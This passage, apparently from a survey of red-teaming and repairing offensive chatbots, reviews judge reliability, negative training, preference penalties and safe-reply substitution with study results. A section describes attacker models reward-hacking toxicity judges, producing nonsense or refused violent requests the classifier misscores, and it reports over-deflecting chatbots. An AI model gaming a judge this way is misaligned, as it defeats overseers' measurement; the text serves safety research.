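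Offensive replies that the judge misses (false negatives) never reach the correction step. If the misses are random, the search will probably elicit a similar reply later, and the judge will catch that one. But if the judge always misses a certain kind of reply, such as the polite insult about reading the menu, the loop never corrects it. Suppose 90 of every 100 offensive replies are crude insults that the judge catches, and the other 10 are sly remarks that it misses. Removing only the crude insults would bring the measured rate to zero, even though the sly remarks remained. Lowering the judge's threshold would catch some of the missed replies, but it would also flag more harmless ones.

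### Bias and disagreement in the labels

Perez and colleagues warn that classifiers of harmful text are often biased, but do not measure the bias in their own. If a group's name appears mostly in abusive comments in the training data, a classifier may learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse. If annotators misread a dialect as rude, the classifier will learn their mistake. Negative training would then discourage the chatbot from mentioning the group or using the dialect, even politely.

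A biased classifier can also distort a test for bias. Perez and colleagues used their classifier to compare how offensively the chatbot talked about different groups. If the classifier was more likely to label a reply offensive when it named certain groups, that bias would have looked like the chatbot's. Some of the classifier's most confident classifications are also debatable. One of the replies it classified with the most confidence said that the world would be better off if someone had killed Hitler as a baby.

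People also disagree about which replies are offensive, as the annotators of BAD did. Offensiveness is often a matter of degree, so someone has to decide whether a reply that offends one person in ten belongs in the training data.

Labels can be unreliable even when the question seems more factual. Casper and colleagues had two people label each of 20,000 statements written by a version of GPT-3 as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The two labels matched for 60.5 percent of the statements. For 27.7 percent, only one person chose "neither", and for 11.7 percent, one chose "true" and the other "false".

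### Attackers that learn the judge's mistakes

An attacker model trained on a classifier's score gets the same reward for a truly offensive reply as for a harmless one that the classifier misjudges. If the misjudged replies are easier to produce, training favors them, which is called reward hacking.

Casper and colleagues tried two judges when they trained attackers to make GPT-3 write false statements. They trained the first judge on CREAK, an existing collection of true and false claims. On claims kept out of training, it correctly identified 78 percent of the true ones and 75 percent of the false ones. The attacker learned to write toxic nonsense that this judge reliably classified as false. They trained the second judge on the 20,000 labeled statements, which included a "neither" label that could cover text that makes no claim. The attacker trained with that judge wrote prompts about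 American politics, and the replies appeared to touch on common subjects of misinformation.

The same thing can happen with offensiveness. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) describes an attack on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with safety training, in which a hate-speech classifier supplied the reward. The attacker wrote violent requests, some of them about invented groups, and the chatbot refused. In four published examples, the classifier gave these exchanges toxicity scores between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard scored them between 0.00 and 0.02. If developers used the classifier's scores for negative training, they would teach the chatbot not to refuse.

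Two other training methods, including one with a novelty reward, had the same problem. Replacing the classifier with Llama Guard reduced the problem. However, the study also used Llama Guard to evaluate the attacks on safety-trained models, so that evaluation could not detect an attacker that had learned to exploit Llama Guard.

Hong and colleagues found no such overfitting in their own attackers. Their reward classifier's scores were highly correlated with those of two other toxicity classifiers. The difference may lie in the models under attack. An attacker can get its reward from replies that really are toxic if the chatbot often gives them, but if the chatbot nearly always refuses, exploiting the classifier's errors may be the easiest way to get a reward. The correlation is also limited evidence, because classifiers trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

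How often an attacker triggers a judge's errors also matters. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies judges that grade answers to questions, not offensiveness, and links exploitation to how often a model produces an answer that the judge wrongly accepts. If the model writes a certain kind of bad answer 4 percent of the time and the judge accepts it 10 percent of the time, 0.4 percent of all answers earn a false reward. In the study's setup, that is about one per training step, or 300 over the run. False rewards at about that scale had led to exploitation in an earlier experiment with a deliberately flawed judge. Testing a judge on the text that an attacker already tends to write may therefore reveal more than measuring its average accuracy.

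### How reliable are language models as judges?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the most detailed recent audit, tested four open judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the classifier from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The researchers used five attack methods with 100 of those requests on four models with roughly 1 to 32 billion weights. They used a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, to select the replies that looked harmful, and people rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

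According to the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of the selected replies (22 percent) harmful. The paper gives the figure as 78 percent, evidently because the percentages for harmful and harmless replies were swapped. So nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms, a higher share than in the example above.

The researchers then tested the other four judges on 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57 percent in one place and 53 percent in another. Changing the threshold for calling a reply harmful would not have helped much. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one ranged from 48 to 64 percent, depending on the attack.

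These were unusually hard cases, because the selection had removed the plain refusals that any judge would recognize. The audit also doesn't measure how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed, since nobody labeled the replies it passed. But the loop trains on flagged replies, so wrongly flagged ones matter a great deal for repair.

People agree with automated judges more often on easier samples. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, people checked a language-model judge on 500 replies and agreed with it on 454, or 91 percent. The judge missed only 3 of 186 unsafe replies but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. If only 3 percent of the replies in a test were unsafe, a judge with those error rates would be right about only 18 percent or so of the replies it flagged. All 43 false alarms began with a clear refusal and went on to discuss the subject harmlessly, for instance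 by explaining the danger or suggesting a legitimate alternative. Training against them would penalize some of the most helpful refusals.

Other work suggests that a judge's reliability depends on the subject and the wording. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares judges on six safety criteria without using correct labels. It finds that they are generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at identifying explicit harm such as violence. Judges also gave contrasting verdicts on the same input. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), paraphrases and minor formatting changes could affect the verdicts, and no judge was reliable in every test.

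Using several judges does not solve the problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously about the replies to a request while consistently disagreeing with the human labels. This is also a reason to be cautious about the correlated scores that Hong and colleagues found.

The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely it is that a judge's false alarm will count as a success. One of the five attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, 10,000 attempts would produce about ten false alarms even against a chatbot that never misbehaved. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate (the share of requests with at least one flagged reply), but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by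 the judge's precision.

The researchers recommend this correction and also advise collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. Both make the measured success rate more trustworthy, but they don't identify which flagged replies are harmless. That has to be known before the correction step penalizes flagged replies.

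## Penalizing the reply that was found

Once a judge has confirmed that a reply is offensive, the most direct correction is to make the chatbot less likely to give it again. Ordinary training raises the probability of a reference reply. In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2020) did the reverse, lowering the probability of the malicious replies their search had found, given the inputs that triggered them. They compare this to how parents teach children to talk, by giving examples of what to say and by pointing out that "I hate you" is impolite.

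### From expected risk to a gradient

Let c(x, y) be 1 if y is a bad reply to the message x, and 0 if it is not. Negative training sets out to minimize the expected risk

L_NEG = E_x E_y [c(x, y)]

where x comes from a set of test inputs and y is a reply sampled from the chatbot. This is the chance that the chatbot gives a bad reply. Changing the weights does not change c, but it does change how often the chatbot gives each reply. Since the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P, the gradient of the risk is

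∇L_NEG = E_x E_y [c(x, y) ∇log P(y | x)]

This step, the log-derivative trick, is standard in reinforcement learning. It lets a program sample replies, keep the bad ones and lower their log-probabilities.

In early experiments, this penalty alone damaged the chatbot's ordinary replies. He and Glass therefore added the usual training loss on real conversations, L_MLE:

L = L_NEG + λ L_MLE

They set λ to 0.1 for the Ubuntu chatbot and to 1 for the Switchboard and OpenSubtitles ones.

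Their algorithm differs from the formula in how it weights bad replies. The formula weights each one by its probability, so a reply that the chatbot would give once in 140,000 tries has almost no influence. The algorithm takes its malicious replies from a list instead of sampling them, and it penalizes every hit at full strength, however rare. It therefore trains the chatbot not to give those replies, which is not quite the same as lowering the overall chance of an offensive reply.

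### Searching, penalizing and searching again

The algorithm works through a list of target sentences:

1. The program runs gibbs-enum, the word-by-word search described earlier, to find a trigger input for a target.
2. If the pair meets the hit criterion, the program changes the weights by one small step that lowers the log-probability of the target after that input.
3. It then takes a message and reply from the training conversations and makes a step, scaled by λ, that raises the log-probability of the real reply.
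4. It repeats the second and third steps until the pair no longer meets the criterion, which usually takes several repetitions.
5. When it has worked through the list, it starts again and searches for new trigger inputs on the updated chatbot.

He and Glass made 20 passes through the list, handling 100 targets at a time. The training is meant to stop the old trigger inputs from working, so the new searches test whether some other input still produces the same target. After enough passes, the search could no longer find a trigger input for many of the targets it had originally hit.

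### Why this penalty needs a stopping rule

The fourth step matters because log p falls without limit as a token's probability p approaches zero. The slope of log p with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − p, so the penalty gets slightly stronger as the token gets rarer, with a slope of 0.999 at p = 0.001. Without a stopping rule, training would keep lowering the probability of a word that the chatbot almost never says, at nearly full strength, and each update would also change weights that other words depend on.

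The unlikelihood loss, by contrast, fades without a stopping rule as the unwanted token becomes less likely. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to stop language models from repeating themselves. If the model gives the unwanted token probability p, the loss is −log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to that token's logit is p. Both approach zero as p does.

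The two penalties push the logits in the same direction and differ only in strength. The gradient of the unlikelihood loss is p / (1 − p) times the gradient of log p. The penalties are equally strong at p = 0.5, and unlikelihood is stronger above that.

This makes unlikelihood suitable for frequent faults, such as repetition. It is much weaker against the replies He and Glass were looking for. Their threshold for the Ubuntu chatbot was a log-probability of −4.08 per word, or about one in 59, where the slope is 0.98 for log p and 0.017 for unlikelihood. A word can therefore be likely enough to count toward a hit and still receive almost no correction from an unlikelihood loss. The hit criterion lets He and Glass use the stronger log p penalty and turn it off in time.

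Welleck and colleagues tested unlikelihood training on a language model trained on Wikipedia articles. Without it, 42.9 percent of the four-word sequences in the model's continuations were repeats under greedy decoding, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. One version of the training penalized tokens that were already in the preceding text. Another had the model write a continuation, then penalized the parts that repeated. Using both versions cut repetition to 5.1 percent and raised perplexity only from 24.59 to 25.37.

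They also ran a control that studies of chatbot repair could copy, penalizing a random 10 percent of the tokens in the model's own continuations, whether or not the tokens were repeats. This cut repetition from 42.9 to 25.3 percent. Penalizing the actual repeats cut it further, to 13 percent, but part of the benefit evidently came from penalizing the model's output at all. He and Glass report no similar test with randomly chosen replies, so their results do not show how much depended on penalizing the right ones.

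### Where the probability goes

A penalty that lowers one token's probability raises the total probability of the others. Suppose a chatbot has written "you are", and its next word is "stupid" with probability 0.4, "dumb" with 0.3, "kind" with 0.2 or "late" with 0.1. Suppose also that training can change each logit independently.

One unlikelihood step of size 1 lowers the logit of "stupid" by p, or 0.4. It raises the logit of every other word j by

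p × p_j / (1 − p)

which is 0.2 for "dumb", 0.133 for "kind" and 0.067 for "late". The softmax then gives the probabilities in the third column. The last column shows what happens if the same step also includes the ordinary training loss, with "kind" as the reference word.

| Next word | Before | "Stupid" penalized | "Stupid" penalized, "kind" as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
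| dumb | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| kind | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| late | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

With the penalty alone, "dumb" gains the most and becomes the most likely word, and the chance of an insult falls only from 0.70 to about 0.65. "Dumb" gains because it was already likely; the calculation ignores its meaning. But synonyms are often likely in the same places, so they can pick up the lost probability. With "kind" as the reference word, both insults become less likely, and the chance of an insult falls to 0.43.

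The extra training loss that He and Glass used does not have this effect, because it is computed on other conversations. It protects the chatbot's replies to ordinary messages but does not teach the chatbot how to reply to the trigger input.

Real networks can't change each logit independently, which partly helps the repair. A current language model has a vector for each token and computes the token's logit by multiplying that vector by its internal summary of the text so far. A step that makes "stupid" less likely moves the summary away from the vector for "stupid", which also lowers the logits of words with similar vectors, and these may well include "dumb". The penalty therefore has two opposing effects on a synonym, and only an experiment can show which is larger.

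### Hits on sentences that were not in the list

He and Glass tested this in part by keeping some malicious sentences out of training. They wrote 500 targets to penalize and another 500 for testing. They also trained a model to paraphrase sentences and used it to add 500 or 2,000 paraphrases to the training list. The paraphrases were imperfect, and one turned a threat to kill into a sentence about killing oneself.

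He and Glass used chatbots with an attention mechanism and the three kinds of conversation from their 2018 study. For Ubuntu and OpenSubtitles, a reply counted as a hit if every word was above the threshold (sample-min). For Switchboard, only the average had to be above it (sample-avg). They ran the whole procedure twice, once allowing any input and once requiring plausible input.

The table gives the percentage of targets hit on the training list and on the unseen list. The perplexity is for ordinary test conversations.

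| Chatbot and number of targets penalized | Training list | Unseen list | Perplexity | Training list, plausible | Unseen list, plausible | Perplexity, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, none | 16.4 | 12.6 | 59.49 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 59.49 |
| Ubuntu, 500 | 0 | 2 | 60.42 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 59.97 |
| Ubuntu, 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 60.72 | 0.1 | 1 | 60.21 |
| Ubuntu, 2,500 | 0.04 | 0 | 62.11 | 0.2 | 0 | 63.37 |
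| Switchboard, none | 27.8 | 27.6 | 42.81 | 19.6 | 21 | 42.81 |
| Switchboard, 500 | 3.8 | 13.4 | 42.91 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 42.70 |
| Switchboard, 1,000 | 2.4 | 5 | 42.96 | 2.1 | 4 | 42.76 |
| Switchboard, 2,500 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 43.51 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 43.24 |
| OpenSubtitles, none | 40.7 | 36.6 | 70.81 | 19.2 | 13.6 | 70.81 |
| OpenSubtitles, 500 | 5.8 | 12.2 | 77.90 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 73.48 |
| OpenSubtitles, 1,000 | 5.2 | 7 | 68.77 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 68.92 |
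| OpenSubtitles, 2,500 | 4.8 | 6 | 74.07 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 75.90 |

On Ubuntu, the search originally hit 63 of the 500 unseen targets. After the chatbot was trained on 500 other sentences, the search hit 10, and after training on 2,500 it hit none. (The paper's text mistakenly gives 12.6 percent, the original rate, as the rate after training.) On Switchboard, training on the first 500 targets cut the hit rate on the training list to a seventh but only halved it on the unseen list. Much of what the chatbot had learned was therefore specific to the penalized sentences. Adding the paraphrases lowered the unseen rate to 2.6 percent.

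The unseen rates fell on every dataset. They should have risen if the penalty had merely moved probability from each insult to its closest paraphrases, so its effect of making similar sentences less likely was evidently larger here. The test was not demanding, though, because the two lists share no complete sentence but contain pairs as close as "you are stupid" and "you are so stupid". The results show that the repair extends to new wordings of the same insults, but not whether it extends to other kinds of insult.

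The gain from paraphrases has at least two possible explanations. A longer list covers more wordings, including some that are probably close to the unseen sentences, and it also gives the program up to five times as many opportunities to penalize the chatbot. Repeating the original 500 targets for longer would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

The rates on OpenSubtitles fell a great deal but stayed well above zero, even for penalized targets. The paper describes all its training-list rates as below 5 percent, but four of the six OpenSubtitles rates are higher, up to 9.2 percent. The extra training loss may be part of the reason, since it works against the penalty by raising the probability of real film dialogue, which contains many insults.

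The penalty had little measured effect on ordinary conversation. Perplexity rose by 1 to 7 percent in the Ubuntu and Switchboard runs with the most targets. On OpenSubtitles it rose by 10 percent in one run and fell in two others, which suggests that it varied for reasons unrelated to the penalty. He and Glass found that more than 90 percent of the ten best beam-search replies to ordinary messages were the same before and after training.

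### What a hit rate of zero means here

The search was weaker than in the 2018 study, with at most 5 sweeps from each of 5 starting messages instead of up to 50 sweeps from 10. He and Glass say that a longer search gives slightly higher hit rates. They used the same search before and after training, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the final rates are minimums, and a zero means only that a short search found nothing. A repaired chatbot might also need a longer search than an unrepaired one, in which case the short search would exaggerate the improvement.

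The criterion is also easy to satisfy. A target stops being a sample-min hit as soon as the probability of one of its words falls below the threshold, and the program then stops penalizing it. On Ubuntu, an insult whose least likely word has a probability of one in 58 counts as a hit, but at one in 60 it does not, even though the chatbot would be almost as likely to give the reply as before.

The training went further than the criterion required. He and Glass plotted the probabilities of the unseen targets word by word for OpenSubtitles, and almost every word had become less likely after its trigger input. This is stronger evidence of a real change than the hit rate alone, but it also points to a different problem, because most of the words in a malicious sentence are harmless.

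### Sparing the common words

The penalty applies to each word of the target. For the target "i hate you", it lowers the probability of "i", of "hate" after "i", of "you" after "i hate", and of the end marker. Words such as "i" and "you" are very common in conversation, and every target includes the end marker. Over 20 passes through hundreds of targets, these tokens receive far more penalties than any insult.

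He and Glass found that the frequent words on their list sometimes became unlikely even in ordinary test conversations, especially when λ was small. They therefore exempted seven tokens from the penalty: the end marker and the words "you", "i", "me", "are", "to" and "do". For "i hate you", the program then penalizes only "hate".

The exemption depends on how common a word is, not on whether it is offensive. In another example from He and Glass, "i shall take my revenge", they would ideally penalize only the last three words, but "shall" is not on the exempt list. Nor are words whose meaning depends on context, such as "kill", which Ubuntu users need as a technical term. The penalty applies to a word after a particular input and the words before it, so the chatbot could in principle learn to avoid "kill" as a threat and keep the technical term. Average perplexity can't show whether the chatbot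 learned this distinction, because losing a single word would hardly change it. He and Glass leave open whether negative training can really teach a chatbot manners.

### Penalizing dull replies

The same study used negative training against stock replies such as "i don't know", which shows more clearly how the end marker can cause problems. During training, the program counted the chatbot's recent replies and penalized any reply that made up more than a set share of them. It didn't have to search for these replies, because they are easy to produce.

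On Switchboard, the most common reply originally accounted for 37.4 percent of greedy replies to test messages. With a limit of 1 percent, its share fell to 9.8 percent, close to the 10 percent in real conversations, and perplexity rose from 42.81 to 44.32. On OpenSubtitles, the share fell from 20 to 0.6 percent with a limit of 0.1 percent, and on Ubuntu from 4.4 to 1.2 percent with a limit of 1 percent. Two existing methods did less well. Training against a second network, itself trained to distinguish the chatbot's replies from human ones, made little difference or made the problem worse. A decoding method that favors replies specific to the message lowered the share to 23 percent on Switchboard and 3.6 percent on OpenSubtitles but did not help on Ubuntu.

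Every penalized reply ends with the end marker, so the chatbot first learned to avoid ending its replies and produced long, ungrammatical ones. Exempting the marker from the penalty completely made the replies extremely short. This fits the calculation above, since penalizing every word except one makes that one more likely. For the marker, He and Glass settled on a tenth of the normal penalty.

Four people then compared 300 replies per dataset from the original and retrained chatbots. They most often called it a tie, but on all three datasets they preferred the retrained chatbot more often than the original, by 36.4 to 18.3 percent on Switchboard and by smaller margins on the others. They judged one reply at a time, so repetition itself could not affect their ratings. Some of the new replies were also unrelated to the message, because the penalty discouraged certain replies without teaching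 the chatbot which ones would be relevant.

### Penalties in preference training

Current language models usually learn from penalties as one part of a larger method. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same message, a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l. Its loss is

L = −(1/β) log σ(β [log P(y_w | x)/P_ref(y_w | x) − log P(y_l | x)/P_ref(y_l | x)])

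P_ref is the model before this training, β is a constant, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Writing a for the value of σ in the formula, the gradient is

(1 − a) [∇log P(y_l | x) − ∇log P(y_w | x)]

The first term in the brackets is the penalty from negative training, and the second is ordinary training on the preferred reply. Both have the weight 1 − a, which starts at one half and shrinks as the gap between the two replies grows.

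Developers who have only the bad replies can drop the preferred one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, did this to make models forget parts of their training data. Their loss for a reply y is

L = (2/β) log(1 + [P(y | x)/P_ref(y | x)]^β)

This loss can't fall below zero, whereas log P has no lower limit. Its gradient is that of log P multiplied by a weight

W = 2P^β / (P^β + P_ref^β)

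At the start, P equals P_ref and W is 1, so even a rare reply receives the full penalty, which it would not under unlikelihood. W then shrinks as the reply becomes less likely than it was originally. When the reply's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its starting value, W is 0.02 if β is 1 and 0.77 if β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, the loss approaches the unlimited penalty.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two penalties on Llama-2-7B-chat using TOFU, a test in which a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. When the model had to forget 1 percent of the authors, minimizing log P worked best at the sixth training step. After that, both the forgetting and the model's general ability deteriorated sharply, and the outputs became gibberish. Stopping early would have helped, but the right step varied between cases with no clear pattern. The bounded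 loss reached a good result and stayed there. Combined with ordinary training on the other authors, it was the only method that passed the test for forgetting 10 percent of the authors while keeping most of the model's ability.

The hit criterion that He and Glass used avoids some of this difficulty by giving each reply its own stopping point, but it requires a probability threshold and a check after every step. The bounded loss replaces the threshold and check with a gradual reduction, though it still depends on the choice of β. Zhang and colleagues tested this loss on facts about authors, not on offensive replies, and suggested trying it on other problems.

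### When the penalty raises another bad reply

None of these changes controls where the lost probability goes. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that penalizing a token by minimizing log p always raises the probability of whichever other token was most likely before the training step. The paper calls this the squeezing effect and finds it strongest when the penalized token was already unlikely.

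This can go wrong when the judge makes a mistake. In the earlier example, suppose the judge wrongly flags "you are late" and training minimizes the log-probability of "late". One step of size 1 cuts the probability of "late" from 0.1 to 0.03. It also raises "stupid" from 0.40 to 0.46 and "dumb" slightly, while "kind" falls from 0.20 to 0.19. An unlikelihood step of the same size would raise "stupid" only to 0.41.

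*SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences. It argues that penalizing unlikely sequences in reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the most likely one. DPO does not always prevent this. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, the weight 1 − a often stays too large when the rejected reply is already very unlikely, so the penalty dominates training.

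How much the squeezing effect matters for a chatbot depends on its most likely reply. In the 2018 study, the chatbots trained on friendly conversations never gave a malicious target under greedy decoding, so the lost probability probably went mostly to ordinary or dull replies. Once someone has provoked a chatbot, however, its most likely replies may all be offensive, in which case penalizing one makes the others more likely.

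*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of substitution in models trained to forget. A model had learned that an invented author writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After training with the bounded loss, the probability measure for this answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model now answered that she mainly writes in English. The training looked successful by the usual measures, which compare the output with the original sentence.

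Their remedy also penalizes the answers that the model is most confident in. One version penalizes the model's most likely tokens at each position, and the other samples whole answers and penalizes those. Li and colleagues report that both versions produced more thorough forgetting than earlier methods on several tests. The second is similar to adding paraphrases, as He and Glass did, except that the alternatives come from the model being repaired and so include answers it is likely to give instead. When the goal is to forget a fact, any confident answer is suspect, but a chatbot's most likely alternative to an insult may be polite, so a developer would have to judge the alternatives before penalizing them.

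Another approach bases the penalty on meaning. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, point out that a loss of the form −log(1 − p) treats every other token as equally good, including near-synonyms of the bad one. Their loss instead pushes the probability-weighted average embedding of the model's possible next tokens away from the embedding of the unsafe token. Moving probability from "stupid" to "dumb" would hardly change that average, so it would barely reduce the loss. Every embedding has length 1, which limits how far the average can get from the unsafe token's embedding, so the loss can't fall indefinitely.

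Lu and colleagues trained Llama 7B on ordinary instructions and 1,000 unsafe replies. Their embedding method and a −log(1 − p) penalty each made the model's replies to 518 toxic prompts nearly safe, according to an automatic score. The penalty can therefore work on a current model even though it does not account for synonyms, but the embedding method needed fewer unsafe examples and better preserved the quality of the replies.

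Adding a preferred reply does not guarantee that it will become more likely. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both replies become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a single message with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely.

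Their explanation is that training moves the model's internal summary in the direction of the vector for the token "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction largely cancels what the two words share, including their negative meaning, and the remaining difference can point toward "Yes" more than toward "No".

The same thing happened with safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two replies to each unsafe request in a set, then trained it to prefer refusals. For more than 70 percent of the requests, both replies were already refusals, so the training penalized one refusal in favor of another. The share of requests the model refused fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. For Gemma-2B-IT, it fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent.

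The researchers then scored how similar the two replies in each pair were in the model's internal representations, and kept only the 5 percent that differed most. This prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate more than adding ordinary training on the preferred replies did. Pairs of two refusals or two harmful replies tended to score highest. For an offensive chatbot, this favors pairing an insult with a plainly courteous reply rather than a milder insult.

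## Replacing the offensive reply with a safe one

Safe-response substitution trains only on the courteous reply, whereas preference training uses both the courteous reply and the insult. The developer keeps the message that drew the offensive reply, replaces the reply with a harmless one, and trains the chatbot on the new pair with the ordinary loss. The offensive reply does not appear in this loss, so it becomes less likely only because the probabilities have to add up to one. In the previous section's example, a chatbot continued "you are" with "stupid" (0.4), "dumb" (0.3), "kind" (0.2) or "late" (0.1). One training step of size 1 toward "kind" lowers "stupid" to 0.26 and "dumb" to 0.22, so the chance of an insult falls from 0.70 to 0.48. The gradient shrinks as the safe word's probability approaches one, so this training does not need the stopping rule that the log p penalty needed.

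### Baked-in safety

Xu and colleagues used substitution to build safety into the chatbot's weights, which they call baking it in. The usual alternative is a separate filter, a classifier that checks messages and replies while the chatbot is running. A filter takes extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an openly released chatbot can simply remove it. Their method needs a classifier only during training:

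1. The classifier checks the last message and the reply in every training example.
2. If it flags either one, the program replaces the reply with a stock safe reply. Otherwise the example stays as it was.
3. The chatbot trains on both groups of examples with the ordinary loss. A weight sets how often training draws a changed example.

In one example, a user writes "I hate everyone" and asks whether that is acceptable. The original reply is "I accept that I hate you too". The changed example keeps the user's message, but the new reply asks whether the user wants to talk about something else and suggests Party City, a chain of party-supply shops.

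Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of stock reply. One was a fixed sentence in which the chatbot apologizes for not knowing what to say and thanks the user for talking to it. The other changed the subject, as in the example, to one of 1,087 topics they considered safe.

The method replaces the reply even when only the user's message is offensive, because a chatbot can offend by agreeing with it. *Just Say No* (2021) found 389 offensive replies among 2,000 from GPT-3 and 179 among 2,000 from DialoGPT. Most were directly offensive, but a substantial minority offended by agreeing with an offensive remark.

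This method uses the repair loop's correction step but does not search for offensive examples. It takes them from existing conversations, so they cover what people happened to write, which may differ from what an attacker would try.

### Why deleting the bad examples is not enough

A simpler use of the classifier is to delete every example it flags. Xu and colleagues tested this on chatbots with 400 million weights. One filter removed an example if the classifier flagged its message or its reply, which left 70 percent of the Reddit training data. Another removed everything by users who had more than 12 percent of their posts flagged, which left 30 percent.

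Deletion lowered the share of the chatbot's replies to Reddit messages that the classifier flagged, from 15.9 percent when untreated to 5.8 percent after the first filter and 11.1 percent after the second. But a chatbot trained this way has few examples of how to answer abuse, and chatbots often copy words from the message they are answering. Abuse is also common. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) cites an estimate that 5 to 30 percent of what users write to conversational systems is abusive.

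Two chatbots trained on cleaned data did badly when people provoked them. DialoGPT's developers left offensive Reddit forums out of its training data. In the adversarial test from Xu and colleagues, human judges still found only 52.8 percent of its replies acceptable, slightly fewer than for BST 2.7B. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) sent sexual harassment to 17 systems, including a small network trained on Reddit data without abusive words. About 44 percent of that network's replies could be read as flirting, and people rated it no more appropriate than two chatbots built for adult entertainment. Both chatbots differed from the others in more than their training data, so neither case is a controlled test of removing offensive text.

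Xu and colleagues compared deletion and substitution on models of the same size. Substitution during the first stage of training cut the share of flagged replies to 0.05 percent, but the chatbot changed the subject far too often. Its F1 in ordinary chat, which here measures word overlap with a person's reply, fell from 0.153 to 0.072. Fine-tuning on polite conversation raised the F1 to 0.187 but reversed most of the safety gain, with 13.2 percent of replies flagged. Adding examples with substituted replies to the fine-tuning data, at the higher of two weights, lowered that rate to 0.2 percent and kept the F1 at 0.186. The chatbots trained on filtered data had almost the same F1 after fine-tuning, with 6.4 and 6.8 percent of replies flagged. Developers therefore have to keep the safe replies in later training, even when the new data is harmless.

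### Safety and engagingness

The main tests used BST 2.7B. For the attack test, Xu and colleagues took 180 BAD dialogues, had each chatbot write the next reply, and asked three people to judge it. For engagingness, people compared two conversations and chose the chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time. The last column is an automatic measure. Xu and colleagues did not use it for filters because it would mostly show how well two classifiers agreed.

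| Version of BST 2.7B | Acceptable replies under attack (%) | Preferred to the undefended version (%) | Flagged replies to Reddit messages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 55.0 | – | 10.0 |
| Baked in, fixed apology | – | 40 | 1.8 |
| Baked in, change of subject | 75.6 | 46 | 0.9 |
| Baked in, change of subject, second classifier | 78.3 | 49 | 1.6 |
| Baked in from the first stage of training | 68.3 | 45 | 0.1 |
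| Separate filter | 87.2 | 45 | – |
| Separate filter, second classifier | 83.9 | 51 | – |
| Separate filter trained on BAD | 94.4 | 47 | – |

Training the chatbot to change the subject made it much safer without making it significantly less engaging. Only the chatbot that gave a fixed apology was significantly less engaging than the undefended one. Small differences in the safety column mean little, since 75.6 and 78.3 percent are only five dialogues apart.

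The same classifier protected the chatbot better as a filter than as a source of training examples. One likely reason is that the filter checks a finished reply, while a chatbot trained on those examples has to start changing the subject before it has written anything to check. The trained chatbot also has to learn the classifier's judgments from examples while learning to hold a conversation.

The best filter had some advantages in this test. Its classifier had trained on other BAD dialogues, and none of the 180 test dialogues came from people attacking that filter. Of the 180, 60 came from attacks on the two fine-tuned change-of-subject chatbots and another 60 from attacks on the two weaker filters.

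The automatic measure is a poor guide to safety under attack. The version with baked-in replies from the first stage of training gave almost no replies to Reddit messages that were flagged, but it was the least safe of the baked-in versions when people tried to provoke it.

### When the chatbot deflects harmless remarks

That version also changed the subject in 97.2 percent of its replies to Reddit messages, but never in friendly conversations with people. It may have learned to deflect anything that reads like Reddit, where the changed examples came from, instead of recognizing offense. The BAD messages came from crowdworkers chatting with a bot, so they probably looked more like the polite conversations in the model's later training.

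The fine-tuned versions had the same fault to a lesser degree, depending on the weight. This table gives the percentage of Reddit messages that got the stock reply and the percentage that still got a flagged reply.

| Weight on changed examples | Fixed apology given | Flagged | Change of subject given | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.1 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 50.4 | 1.8 | 12.6 | 5.6 |
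| 0.5 | 57.0 | 1.4 | 29.3 | 3.3 |
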